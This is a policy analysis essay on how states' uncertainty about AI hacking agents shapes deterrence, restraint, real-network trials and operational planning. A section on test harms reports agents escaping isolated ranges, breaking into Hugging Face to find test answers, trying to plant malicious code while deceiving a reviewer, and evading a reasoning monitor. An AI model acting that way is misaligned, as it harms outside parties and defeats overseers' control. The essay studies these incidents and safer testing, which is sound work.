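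Recent attacks are hard to interpret as evidence for or against deterrence. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren 2026) describes a campaign by Iran-backed hackers that affected water utilities in at least 12 American states in July, and cites a report that Iranian operators shut down a British power plant for four days. Iran's beliefs about American and British cyber capabilities did not prevent these attacks. But nobody can count any attacks they did prevent because, as Libicki points out, that would require knowing what Iran would have done without the threat.

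## Does doubt about its own strength make a state hold back?

A state that doubts its AI agent may leave it unused, even if no rival has threatened the state. Poor odds of success can also make a state hold back, but doubt means being unsure what the odds are. If a state has only one try and cares only about its average gain, it should treat uncertain estimates that average a 50% chance of success just like a measured 50% chance. Doubt itself restrains a state only if there is a further reason to hold back, such as a possible disaster that tests have not ruled out or the chance to learn more by waiting.

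### Failure and unintended damage

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in an interview that a failed operation can embarrass leaders and expose the state's methods, and that success is hard to promise (The Record, *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*). Networks change all the time, so an attack that worked two hours ago may fail when operators launch it. A military therefore can't keep finished cyberattacks ready for later use as it does bombing plans.

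This argument is mostly about poor or changing odds. Doubt probably gives officials another reason to hold back, because they expect blame if an attack fails. After a failure, a minister can more easily defend approving an attack with a measured 50% chance of success than one whose odds nobody had measured. The fear of blame should be much weaker if a failure would stay secret.

A state unsure of its own strength has a better reason to hold back if it fears that the damage will spread. The makers of Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, took great care to hide it, and it went undetected for 17 months, but the code still escaped. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) suggest that the attackers may have given too little weight to the consequences of an escape, such as weakening the precedent against industrial sabotage.

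Officials can sensibly hold back when they don't know how likely their agent is to spread. Suppose an operation has an expected gain of 2, but the state would lose 100 if its agent spread to hospitals in a neutral country. A 2% chance of spreading would cancel the gain. After 20 test runs without any spread, the upper limit on that chance is still 14%, at 95% confidence. The state would need 149 clean runs to bring the limit below 2%, and its test range may not include the connections through which the agent would reach a hospital.

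### Saving a capability for later

Using a secret flaw today may mean losing it, but an unused flaw can also stop working when the target's owner finds and fixes it. Axelrod and Iliev's model weighs these risks. "Stealth" (*S*) is the chance that a flaw will still work next year if the state uses it now, and "persistence" (*P*) is the chance that it will still work if the state doesn't. The stakes change from year to year, and the state uses the flaw only when they reach a threshold it has chosen. The value of the flaw is then

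*V* = *qG* ÷ [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

where *q* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* is the average stakes when they do, and *w* is a discount for later gains, which the authors set at 0.9.

In the main example, the stakes vary like the roll of a die, from 1 to 6. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the best threshold is 3, which makes the flaw worth 5.77, compared with only 2.94 if the state waits for a 6. If persistence is only 0.1 and stealth 0.05, the state should use the flaw at once, whatever the stakes. It should be more patient if rare crises matter far more than ordinary years, as they often do in international affairs.

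The model assumes that the flaw works. If it worked only half the time, and a failed attempt was as likely to use it up as a successful one, every gain would halve but the best threshold would still be 3. Doubt about whether an attack will work is therefore not by itself a reason to save it, though the threshold rises to 4 if the state also loses 2 with each failure.

Doubt about how easily the agent could find a replacement may matter more. Suppose a state thinks its stealth is 0.4, but its agent finds new flaws so easily that its effective stealth is 0.8. The best threshold is then 1, so the state is passing up operations it should carry out. A state could plausibly make this mistake if it has not tried very hard to elicit its agent's abilities.

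AI is also making it riskier to wait. ProPublica reported that in May 2026 Microsoft was racing to fix weaknesses that Mythos was uncovering in its code at an unprecedented rate. If other software makers do the same, the flaws that states hold will stay usable for less time, and states will have more reason to use them sooner.

### Waiting for a better agent or a better test

A state that is unsure of its agent's success rate can gain more by waiting than a state that knows the rate. The state in the earlier example thinks its agent's success rate is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, so it gains 1 on average if it attacks now. If it first tests the agent on a good copy of the target and learns the true rate, it will attack only if the rate is 80%, for an expected gain of 5.2. There is a 50% chance of that, so waiting is worth 2.6 on average, before subtracting the cost of the tests. A state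 that already knows its rate is 50% gains 1 on average whether it attacks now or later.

The doubtful state should therefore wait unless it thinks the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is above about 62%. It could also learn by trying the agent on a real network, but that carries its own risks.

A state might also wait for a better model, since GPT-6 Astra beat the Zero Energy range where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. But a state could make the same argument before every release and never act, and the target's defenders will probably get better models too.

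### When a state discovers hidden strength

A state that underrates itself may also accept compromises it would otherwise reject. The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed wars on mutual optimism, in which each side expects to get more by fighting than by negotiating. James Fearon developed the idea in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War is costly, so under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. States may still fail to agree on one because they can't trust each other to keep to it, or because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

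Suppose states A and B are disputing territory worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A thinks it would win with probability *p*A, while B thinks A would win with probability *p*B. War would cost them *c*A and *c*B. A expects to get *p*A − *c*A by fighting, so it will accept any share at least that large. B expects to get 1 − *p*B − *c*B, so it will give A at most *p*B + *c*B. A deal that satisfies both exists when

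*p*A − *p*B ≤ *c*A + *c*B

In this example, war costs each side 0.1.

| Situation | A's belief that A would win | B's belief that A would win | Least A will accept | Most B will give | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A secretly finds that its agent is much better than it thought | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | No |
| B finds out too | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Yes |

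A's engineers may have achieved this with a model that A already had, by using a better scaffold and a larger token budget. A's low estimate of its own strength had helped to keep the peace. The discovery ended that by raising the difference between the two beliefs to 0.25, which is more than the combined costs of 0.2.

B would only have to raise its estimate from 0.50 to 0.55 to make a deal possible again, which it could do without learning everything. But A can't convince B just by telling it about the discovery, because a state that had discovered nothing would say the same to get a better deal. A demonstration would use up some of the strength that A was trying to prove.

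In the example, a deal remains possible until A's belief rises above 0.70, so only a very large discovery would rule one out. Few hacking agents could change the odds of a war that much. In *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (2022), Schneider and two colleagues analysed two years of crisis games with more than 500 players and found that cyber operations had little influence on the overall violence. Players mainly used them to shape public accounts of the crisis before a war and to support military operations once the crisis had escalated.

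The danger is more realistic in a conflict that costs little, such as a secret exchange of cyberattacks. If both sides start with a belief of 0.50 and fighting costs each only 0.02, a discovery that raises A's belief to 0.55 is enough to rule out a deal.

### Shared ignorance and private knowledge

If neither state knows how good A's agent is and both put its chance of winning at 0.50, they agree on the odds. A deal is therefore possible however unsure they are, and cautious leaders may be especially keen to take it.

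*How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub, 2016) found that greater uncertainty about how a war would end makes war less likely. Its measure of this uncertainty works for any number of states, which matters because states deciding whether to fight also consider what third parties might do, as Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) explains. But uncertainty about a whole war is different from a state's doubt about its own new weapon, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI.

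A new weapon can make states more likely to fight if they reach different conclusions about it. Tchaouchev (2025), in *Learning When to Fight*, studied 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463. Cannon had recently become good enough to break down walls, but many Europeans still thought their fortifications were safe. In 1453 the Ottomans used cannon to breach the walls of Constantinople, and the news spread slowly. Tchaouchev used the cost of transport from the city to estimate how soon each region heard the details. Regions one standard deviation closer had about one fewer siege on average over the next decade, probably because defenders who knew what cannon could do were more willing to surrender. The effect was strongest just after 1453 and faded as the news reached everyone.

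These findings are compatible, because uncertainty about war seems to encourage caution when both sides share it, while a new weapon causes trouble when each side forms its own opinion of it. Public tests such as AISI's may reduce disagreement about AI models, as the news from Constantinople did about cannon, but they show much less about what a particular agency can do with its own tools and access.

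Shared ignorance may not last, because states have reasons to create secrets. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no private information and invest in military strength before they bargain. Each has a reason to keep the other uncertain of its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Improving an AI agent is an investment in military strength that is unusually easy to hide.

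A state can also create a secret by testing itself. Another paper called *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that doesn't know its own strength but can spend resources to learn it privately. Its rival can't tell whether it has done so and makes a single offer, and the state accepts or goes to war. If the rival thinks the state hasn't tested itself, it offers the least that an untested state would accept. But that offer makes a test most useful to the state, because an untested state would be undecided between accepting and fighting, and the result could easily change its mind.

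Suppose the state's chance of winning could be anything from 25% to 75%, and war would cost each side about 19% of the value of what they are disputing. The model then gives these results.

| Cost of learning | What the state does | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 0.016 | Always learns its strength | 25% |
| From about 0.016 to 0.063 | Sometimes learns | Rises from 25% to nearly 40% |
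| More than about 0.063 | Never learns | None |

The risk is highest when learning is almost too expensive to be worthwhile. The state then learns less often, but its rival also makes less generous offers, which affects the risk more.

Learning can also prevent a war. If uncertainty is large compared with the cost of war, the rival may make an offer so low that an untested state would reject it. A state that has discovered it is weak would accept the offer.

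Running an AI agent hundreds of times on a simulated network costs little compared with what is at stake in most disputes between states, so governments can't rely on staying equally ignorant of what their agents can do in tests. They may stay ignorant for longer about what an agent could do to a real target, because that is harder to learn.

### Libya in 2011

In at least one reported case, officials discussed a cyberattack and rejected it. In March 2011, just before American-led air strikes on Libya, the Obama administration considered breaking into the networks of Libya's air defences to stop radars from passing information to missile batteries. Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker reported the debate that October in a New York Times article, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *U.S. considered cyberwarfare in Libya*. The United States used aircraft, cruise missiles and drones instead.

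The officials interviewed said they had been confident that the attack could disrupt the air defences and stay within Libyan networks. But a central reason for rejecting it was that it might not be ready in time, because government forces were about to overrun the rebel city of Benghazi. Operators would first have had to find a way in and write code for those particular systems. Officials also worried about setting a precedent for Russia and China, about whether the president would have to inform Congress, and about revealing American capabilities in a fairly minor conflict.

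Brookings' *Quick thoughts on the U.S. government's refusal to use cyberattacks in Libya* found the concerns about readiness and secrecy plausible but doubted the legal explanation, since the air strikes raised similar legal questions and put American lives at greater risk. It added that the worry about precedent seemed weak because Stuxnet and other cyberattacks had already taken place.

So the United States probably held back partly because it doubted that it could prepare the attack in time. The officials' confidence in the attack's effects is hard to assess, because they spoke anonymously about an attack that never took place. The United States also had a good alternative. The AFP report *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011) quoted a senior defence official as saying that the administration was never "close to pulling the trigger".

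A few weeks later, planners suggested a much smaller cyberattack to hide the helicopters in the bin Laden raid from Pakistani radar. That was also rejected, and the raid used radar-evading helicopters instead. One official compared cyber capabilities to "the Ferrari that you keep in the garage", which suggests a wish to save a valuable capability rather than doubt that it works.

A state can also hold back for reasons unrelated to the weapon. *U.S. Had Cyberattack Planned if Iran Nuclear Negotiations Failed* (Sanger and Mazzetti, 2016) describes Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid. The United States shelved it after the two countries reached a nuclear deal.

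AI may weaken some of the old reasons for caution. An agent that can explore a network within hours could let a state prepare an attack much faster. Attitudes in Washington may also have changed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, reported that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI.

### Restraint in wargames

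Wargames provide more cases, although the players know that nobody will get hurt. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* reviews six crisis games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack. They usually said they feared escalation, including that cyberattacks could "lead to nuclear war". In the sixth, a leader unusually willing to take risks used cyberattacks early.

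*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a later experiment, comes closer to testing the effect of doubt. It had 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first stage, a rival stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Some teams, chosen at random, had a hack that could stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons. Others were told that the rival had such a hack against them. A third group was in both situations and a fourth in neither.

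Teams that had only the vulnerability had reason to doubt that their own nuclear weapons would work, and many became more cautious. In the first stage, 60% of these players said the vulnerability encouraged nuclear restraint, and 48% said so in the second. None of these teams used nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that doubt about its own strength can restrain a government, at least in a game. But some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders or automated systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which makes an accidental war more likely.

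Teams with a hack behaved very differently, although the researchers described it in almost the same uncertain terms. Among those without the vulnerability, 45% used the hack in the first stage and 82% in the second. Teams that also had the vulnerability used it about half as often in the first stage, but 92% used it in the second. Only teams with the hack used nuclear weapons. Most teams that used the hack wanted to limit the rival's ability to launch a nuclear attack, and many thought hacking was less likely to escalate the crisis than other options.

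Schneider and colleagues thought the players were probably overconfident, but the briefing said that the hack had "a high probability of success". Stronger evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams that had no hack, because more than 30% of them still included one in their second-stage plan. But the experiment can't show whether doubt about a hack restrains its owner, because no team received one with poor or unknown odds.

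The teams that held back mostly had other motives. Many saved the hack for later, and others feared nuclear retaliation or unintended effects. Threats also restrained some players in Tantalus, a game in which players choose an action, hear any threats against it, and can then change their minds (Booth and Reddie, *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, 2026). Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one. An outsider who saw only the final moves could easily have mistaken these players' restraint for doubt about their own strength.

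Secrecy also limits wargames. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, argue that knowledge of cyber weapons is too divided among different people for cyber wargames to be very realistic. A game about AI agents would have the further problem that even the people with access might not know what the agents could do.

### Officials who feel no doubt

Doubt can't make a state hold back if its leaders don't feel it. In Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates of the chance that statements about international affairs were true. When they put the chance at 90%, the statements were true only about 58% of the time. 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain in every answer. They were also especially likely to believe false statements.

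Suppose an operation is worth attempting only if it has at least a 70% chance of success. Officials who feel 90% sure it will succeed would approve it, but if their judgement is as poor as in the survey, only about 58% of such operations would succeed.

Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and careful analysis can correct some of their mistakes. The same article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident.

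Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty makes peace more likely when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it doesn't. Leaders are most prone to unjustified certainty if they have no combat experience or leave the officials who run diplomacy out of the assessment. Secrecy around AI programmes may make the second problem especially likely, because few diplomats will know about them.

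In Friedman's study, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. An agency could easily give this training to everyone who approves its operations, but the training might improve their survey answers without improving their decisions in a crisis.

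## Does doubt push a state to experiment on real systems?

Officials who are unsure of their AI agent can test it on a real network, perhaps one that matters little, rather than leave it unused. They may learn more than they would from a simulation, but the test could also harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

### What a trial is worth

The state in the earlier example thinks its agent's success rate is equally likely to be 80% (a strong agent) or 20% (a weak one). This time, using the agent in a crisis has a payoff of 10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. Without a trial, the overall chance of success is 50%, so using the agent has an expected payoff of 0, the same as doing nothing.

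If the state runs one trial and the agent succeeds, the chance that the agent is strong rises from 50% to 80%. Its chance of success in the crisis is then

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

and using it has an expected payoff of 3.6. If the trial fails, the chance of success in the crisis falls to 32%, so the state leaves the agent unused and gets 0. The two results are equally likely, so the trial is worth half of 3.6, or 1.8.

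Suppose the trial also has a 10% chance of causing an incident, such as damage to a hospital's systems, with a loss of 20. The expected loss is 2, which is more than the trial is worth, so the state should not run it. More trials would not help much, because even knowing for certain whether the agent is strong would be worth only 3.

Other assumptions give different answers.

| Change to the example | Worth of one trial | Incident risk below which it pays |
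|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 9% |
| The crisis has only a 25% chance of happening | 0.45 | About 2% |
| The trial has a 30% chance of alerting the target and ruining the capability | 1.26 | About 6% |
| The state is already 90% sure that its agent is strong | 0 | Never pays |
| An incident costs the state only 5 | 1.8 | 36% |

A state that is 90% sure that its agent is strong would use it even after a failed trial, so the trial can't change its decision. A state that thinks its agent is equally likely to be strong or weak has the most to learn from a trial. Doubt therefore gives a state a reason to experiment, but often not enough to justify the risk.

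The last row matters because other people may bear most of the harm. If an incident causes a total loss of 20 but the state bears only 5 of it, the state's expected gain from the trial is 1.3, while everyone else's expected loss is 1.5. The state would go ahead even though the trial does more harm than good overall. Compensation or reprisals could make the state lose more, but probably only if someone worked out who was responsible.

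### Was Ukraine a proving ground?

Russia is the usual example of a state that experimented on real systems. Park and Walstrom (2017), in *Cyberattack on Critical Infrastructure*, describe how intruders took control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015 and cut power to more than 200,000 customers. A year later, another attack shut down a transmission station near Kyiv. In a Wired cover story quoted by Axios (2017), the journalist Andy Greenberg reported a theory among security analysts that Russia was using Ukraine as a "cyberwar testing ground". According to an interview with him on the public radio station KSUT (2017), the supposed purpose was to perfect attacks that Russia could later use against the United States.

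CBS News' *Was Russian hacking of Ukraine's power grid a test run* reported that the second attack was more sophisticated than the first, as the theory would predict. But engineers ended the second blackout in about an hour, and a news article quoted on the Election Law Blog asked why anyone would build such an advanced weapon for so short an outage. Russia may have been experimenting, but it may also have tried and failed to do lasting damage, or wanted to frighten people. Chatham House's *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice* (2023) explains that Russian thinking treats technical and psychological operations as parts of the same effort, so even a short blackout in the capital could have served its purpose.

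The rival explanation is that Russia attacked because it was in a conflict with Ukraine. Cyberattacks had already accompanied the Crimea referendum in 2014, according to Asia Times, and pro-Russian hackers deleted files from Ukraine's election computers four days before that year's presidential vote. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* inferred from the timing of some later operations that Russia had meant them to support its conventional forces, though the operations failed. OODA Loop, a security news site, argued that the attacks had less to do with testing than with the survival of the Russian regime.

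Ukrainian officials reported in January 2023 that all the attacks they had studied used known techniques (The Next Web, 2023). This is only weak evidence against the idea that Ukraine was a laboratory for new weapons, because a state can learn a lot by trying an old technique on a new target. The officials were also describing the full-scale war, not the earlier attacks on the grid.

Thomas Rid of King's College London suggested a third possibility, in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted. He thought Russia was testing "what they can get away with". If so, Russia was learning how much other governments would tolerate, and may never have doubted its own technical ability.

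These explanations are compatible, because an attack with an ordinary purpose also produces information. If the trial in the example were also worth 0.5 as an operation, its total worth would rise to 2.3, above the expected cost of 2. A state at war can therefore learn about its weapons at little extra cost. Russia almost certainly learned from its attacks on Ukraine, but the public evidence doesn't show that it attacked to learn, or that its officers had doubts they wanted to settle.

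Ukraine also learned from earlier attacks. In an interview reported by the technology site Fudzilla, its cybersecurity chief said the country had studied them closely and used a quiet period after 2017 to prepare. That period followed NotPetya, a destructive Russian attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and harmed many organisations outside the conflict. The preparation probably helped Ukraine withstand the attacks of 2022, so anything Russia had learned about Ukrainian defences in 2016 may have been badly out of date by then.

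### What continuous operations teach

A state that constantly operates on foreign networks gets regular evidence of its own ability without arranging special trials. The United States long had little of this evidence, at least in its armed forces. C4ISRNET (2019), a military technology news site, cited a senator who said the Pentagon had gone five years without an offensive cyber operation. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon nevertheless built 133 cyber teams and kept them mostly in reserve. Commanders could judge such teams mainly by how they did in exercises.

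In 2018, Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", the kind of continuous operation, including on foreign networks, that Fischerkeller and Harknett favour. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* defends it as a way to keep the initiative. As a by-product, the state learns about its own strength, because its operators find out how often they get in, how long they stay unnoticed and which tools fail. They could learn the same things about an AI agent.

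This evidence can still mislead. Operators tend to choose networks they expect to get into, so their success rate will be higher than it would be against targets a minister picked. Most of their work may also be espionage, and reading a power company's email doesn't show that an agent can turn off the power. Earlier results also become less useful as rivals adapt. Experts told C4ISRNET (2019) that regularly hunting for hackers forces them to keep changing their methods.

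Officials also have to record the right information. In an interview quoted by HSToday, Cyber Command's outgoing chief of staff, Major General John Morrison, said the command judged its operations by outcomes rather than metrics, and asked whether it had enabled "the collective defense of the nation". That is a reasonable test of a strategy, but a commander could not use it to learn how often an agent succeeds.

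A state can gain some of this knowledge without using a foreign network. In the 2019 Cyber Flag exercise, a team of US Marines and British personnel worked on a closed virtual network. C4ISRNET (2019) reported that they learned about planning, command and intelligence sharing. All three affect what a state can achieve with an AI agent.

### When the test itself does harm

A state can cause an incident without meaning to touch a real system. In July 2026, AI agents in two separate capability tests acted against real people or organisations outside the tests.

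AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which the institute ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

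AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI faced the same circular problem as the planners of Castle Bravo. It was running the test to find out what the models could do, but it needed to know that already to judge whether the test was safe.

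OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models escaped isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and was not running its usual monitoring on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not understand its significance.

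Much of the burden fell on Hugging Face, which had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The company first tried to defend itself with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards hindered its work, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The breach also set OpenAI back, since it paused some of its training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August.

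An accident can also reveal a capability a state would rather hide. Three days after OpenAI admitted its role, Australia's signals intelligence agency publicly cited the test as a demonstration of advanced AI hacking (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). A rival agency could learn just as much from another state's failed experiment.

To find the limit of a model's ability, a tester has to set tasks that the model may be unable to do, and these may also be the tasks most likely to push it into doing something forbidden. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark in use, had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI thought this contributed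 to agents going out of bounds but did not fully explain it, because some agents with correct instructions did so too.

About 8% of AISI's runs involved unsanctioned action, but a state can't assume the same rate for its own tests. When Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, it found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, an outside testing company's faulty setup had left the internet accessible. OpenAI (2026) described a similar mistake at Irregular, where a model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company did not find until August. An agency that knows of no incidents in its own tests may have overlooked some.

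### Safer tests and what they miss

The most informative test would give an agent everything a real attacker has and leave its safeguards off, but it would also be the most dangerous. After the July incidents, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Testers can move closer to that standard in several ways, but each makes the test less like a real attack.

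A tester can close a cyber range by cutting it off completely from the outside world. The agent then can't harm outsiders, but it also meets no real users. Designers can restore some realism with varied operating systems, network layouts and defensive tools, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The range stays closed only if its barriers hold, and the barriers around OpenAI's range failed.

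Closed ranges are particularly poor at showing whether an agent will stay within its target. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about predicting what they would do in reality. A commander would have the same trouble predicting whether an agent would keep to a foreign ministry's network.

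Testers can also watch the agent during the test and stop it when it goes out of bounds. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring allows a more realistic test, but the tester never learns whether the forbidden step would have worked, and false alarms may cut short runs that were going well. Monitors can also miss violations. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

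**Limited network access.** Testers can also limit an agent's network access to downloading approved tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Under these limits, an agent can't do some things a human attacker would, such as looking up the target's staff or searching for leaked passwords, so its score may be too low. Even narrow access carries some risk, as OpenAI's models got out through a service the company had left open for installing software.

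Clear instructions are a cheaper way to reduce the risk of an incident. AISI had not told its agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. If the incident risk in the worked example fell from 10% to 0.1%, the expected cost would fall from 2 to 0.02. But instructions that make a model more careful may also make it less likely to attack, which would lower its score. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance published in November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends limiting what the agent can reach and practising an emergency shutdown.

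### Restraint or experiment

A state can usually learn something about its agent without a trial on a real network. Suppose the state in the example first runs its agent hundreds of times on a closed range, at no risk to anyone, and learns whether it is strong or weak there. There is a 25% chance that the range is misleading, so that an agent that looks strong is really weak, or the other way round. Together, these runs are worth 1.5, nearly as much as the 1.8 from one real trial.

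A real trial after that would add only 0.3 points, so it would be worthwhile only if the risk of a 20-point incident were below 1.5%. If better intelligence about the target reduced the chance of a misleading range to 20% or less, one real trial would add nothing, because its result could no longer change the decision. So if a state can copy its target fairly well, doubt is a good reason to experiment on a range but not on someone else's network.

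A state can also test the agent on its own government's networks, as the NSA's red teams reportedly did with Mythos. These have real users and real defenders, and the government that orders the test bears most of the damage if it goes wrong. AISI said in April that it would start tracking how AI-run searches for weaknesses perform on real systems. Results from such systems would be less useful for a target with very different software and staff.

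A trial on a foreign network makes most sense when a crisis is likely soon, the state knows too little about the target to build a good copy of it, and the state would decide whether to use the agent based on the result. The operators must also be able to stop the agent at once, and an incident must be unlikely to affect anyone else. These conditions will seldom all be met, because a state that knows too little to build a good copy will usually also know too little to predict where the agent might spread.

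Governments may still experiment more than they should. They can leave much of the harm to foreigners and private companies, and they can present a trial as an ordinary spying operation. They want the trial because they don't know how capable their agent is, but for the same reason they may underestimate the risk. AISI and OpenAI both made that mistake in July, even though they had expert staff and no international crisis to hurry them.

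## How does doubt enter a decision to use AI in an operation?

However carefully a state has tested its agent, someone must still decide whether to send it against a particular network. Suppose a military planner wants to cut the power to an enemy radar site for an hour while helicopters fly past. Doubt about the agent affects her judgment of how likely it is to succeed on time, whether the defenders will notice it, and what else might lose power. It also affects her judgment of what the state will be unable to use again afterwards and who must approve the operation.

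The Pentagon's public doctrine for cyber operations, Joint Publication 3-12, covers much of this. For example, it expects planners to weigh the intelligence they would lose by acting. It sets no general minimum for the chance of success, and a single figure would make little sense. A spy agency that wants documents from any of 20 ministries can use an agent that usually fails. The helicopter planner needs a more reliable one, because the crews may die if the radar stays on. She also needs the agent to finish by a certain minute, so a 60% success rate in ten-hour trials may be useless to her.

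### Several attempts on one network

Suppose the agent succeeded in 60% of its trials and has enough time for three independent attempts. At that rate, it has about a 94% chance of getting in. If the defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each attempt, they have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of noticing at least one of the three.

The planner can reduce that risk by making one attempt at a time and stopping once the agent is in. The table is based on the assumption that detection doesn't stop the agent and is equally likely whether an attempt succeeds or fails.

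| Plan | Agent gets in | Defenders notice | Agent gets in unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Three attempts at once | 94% | 49% | 48% |
| Up to three, stopping after a success | 94% | 28% | 68% |
| Up to three, but all fail for the same reason or none do | 60% | 32% | 48% |

Making three attempts at once does not help a planner who needs secrecy. Making them one at a time is much better, but only if failures are independent. If the site runs a security product that the agent can never get past, repeated attempts only give the defenders more chances to notice the agent.

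She can't tell from a first failure which situation she is in, because the first attempt had a 40% chance of failing under both explanations. If she thought the two explanations equally likely before the attempt, she should still think so after it fails, and a second attempt then has only a 30% chance of working.

The planner could learn more from the test records if the testers ran the agent many times on each network. Suppose they used ten networks, and the agent always beat six and never beat the other four. The 60% average would then be wrong for every network in the test. It also depends on the testers' choices, since replacing three of the easy networks with hard ones would cut it to 30% without any change in the agent. She needs intelligence about the radar site to judge which group its network resembles.

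### Who must approve

In the United States, many of these decisions no longer go to the White House. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* explains that NSPM-13, a 2018 presidential memorandum, let the military start cyber operations without White House approval. Hot Air's *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020) reposted a report that another secret order had made it easier for the CIA to approve its own cyber operations.

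When the Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13, Representative Mike Gallagher objected to more oversight because the memorandum let the military act quickly in time-sensitive operations, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*. The number of operations also favours delegation. The total in Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) averages about 22 missions a day, far more than a president's staff could review one by one.

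Political leaders can still step in. In early 2025, 23ABC and other outlets reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had suspended Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, though the Pentagon later denied it. DiMolfetta reported in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that the White House planned to re-examine NSPM-13. The new strategy came out in March 2026, and Rudd (2026) told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that it gave cyber forces "additional operational latitude". NSPM-13 is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much its rules have changed.

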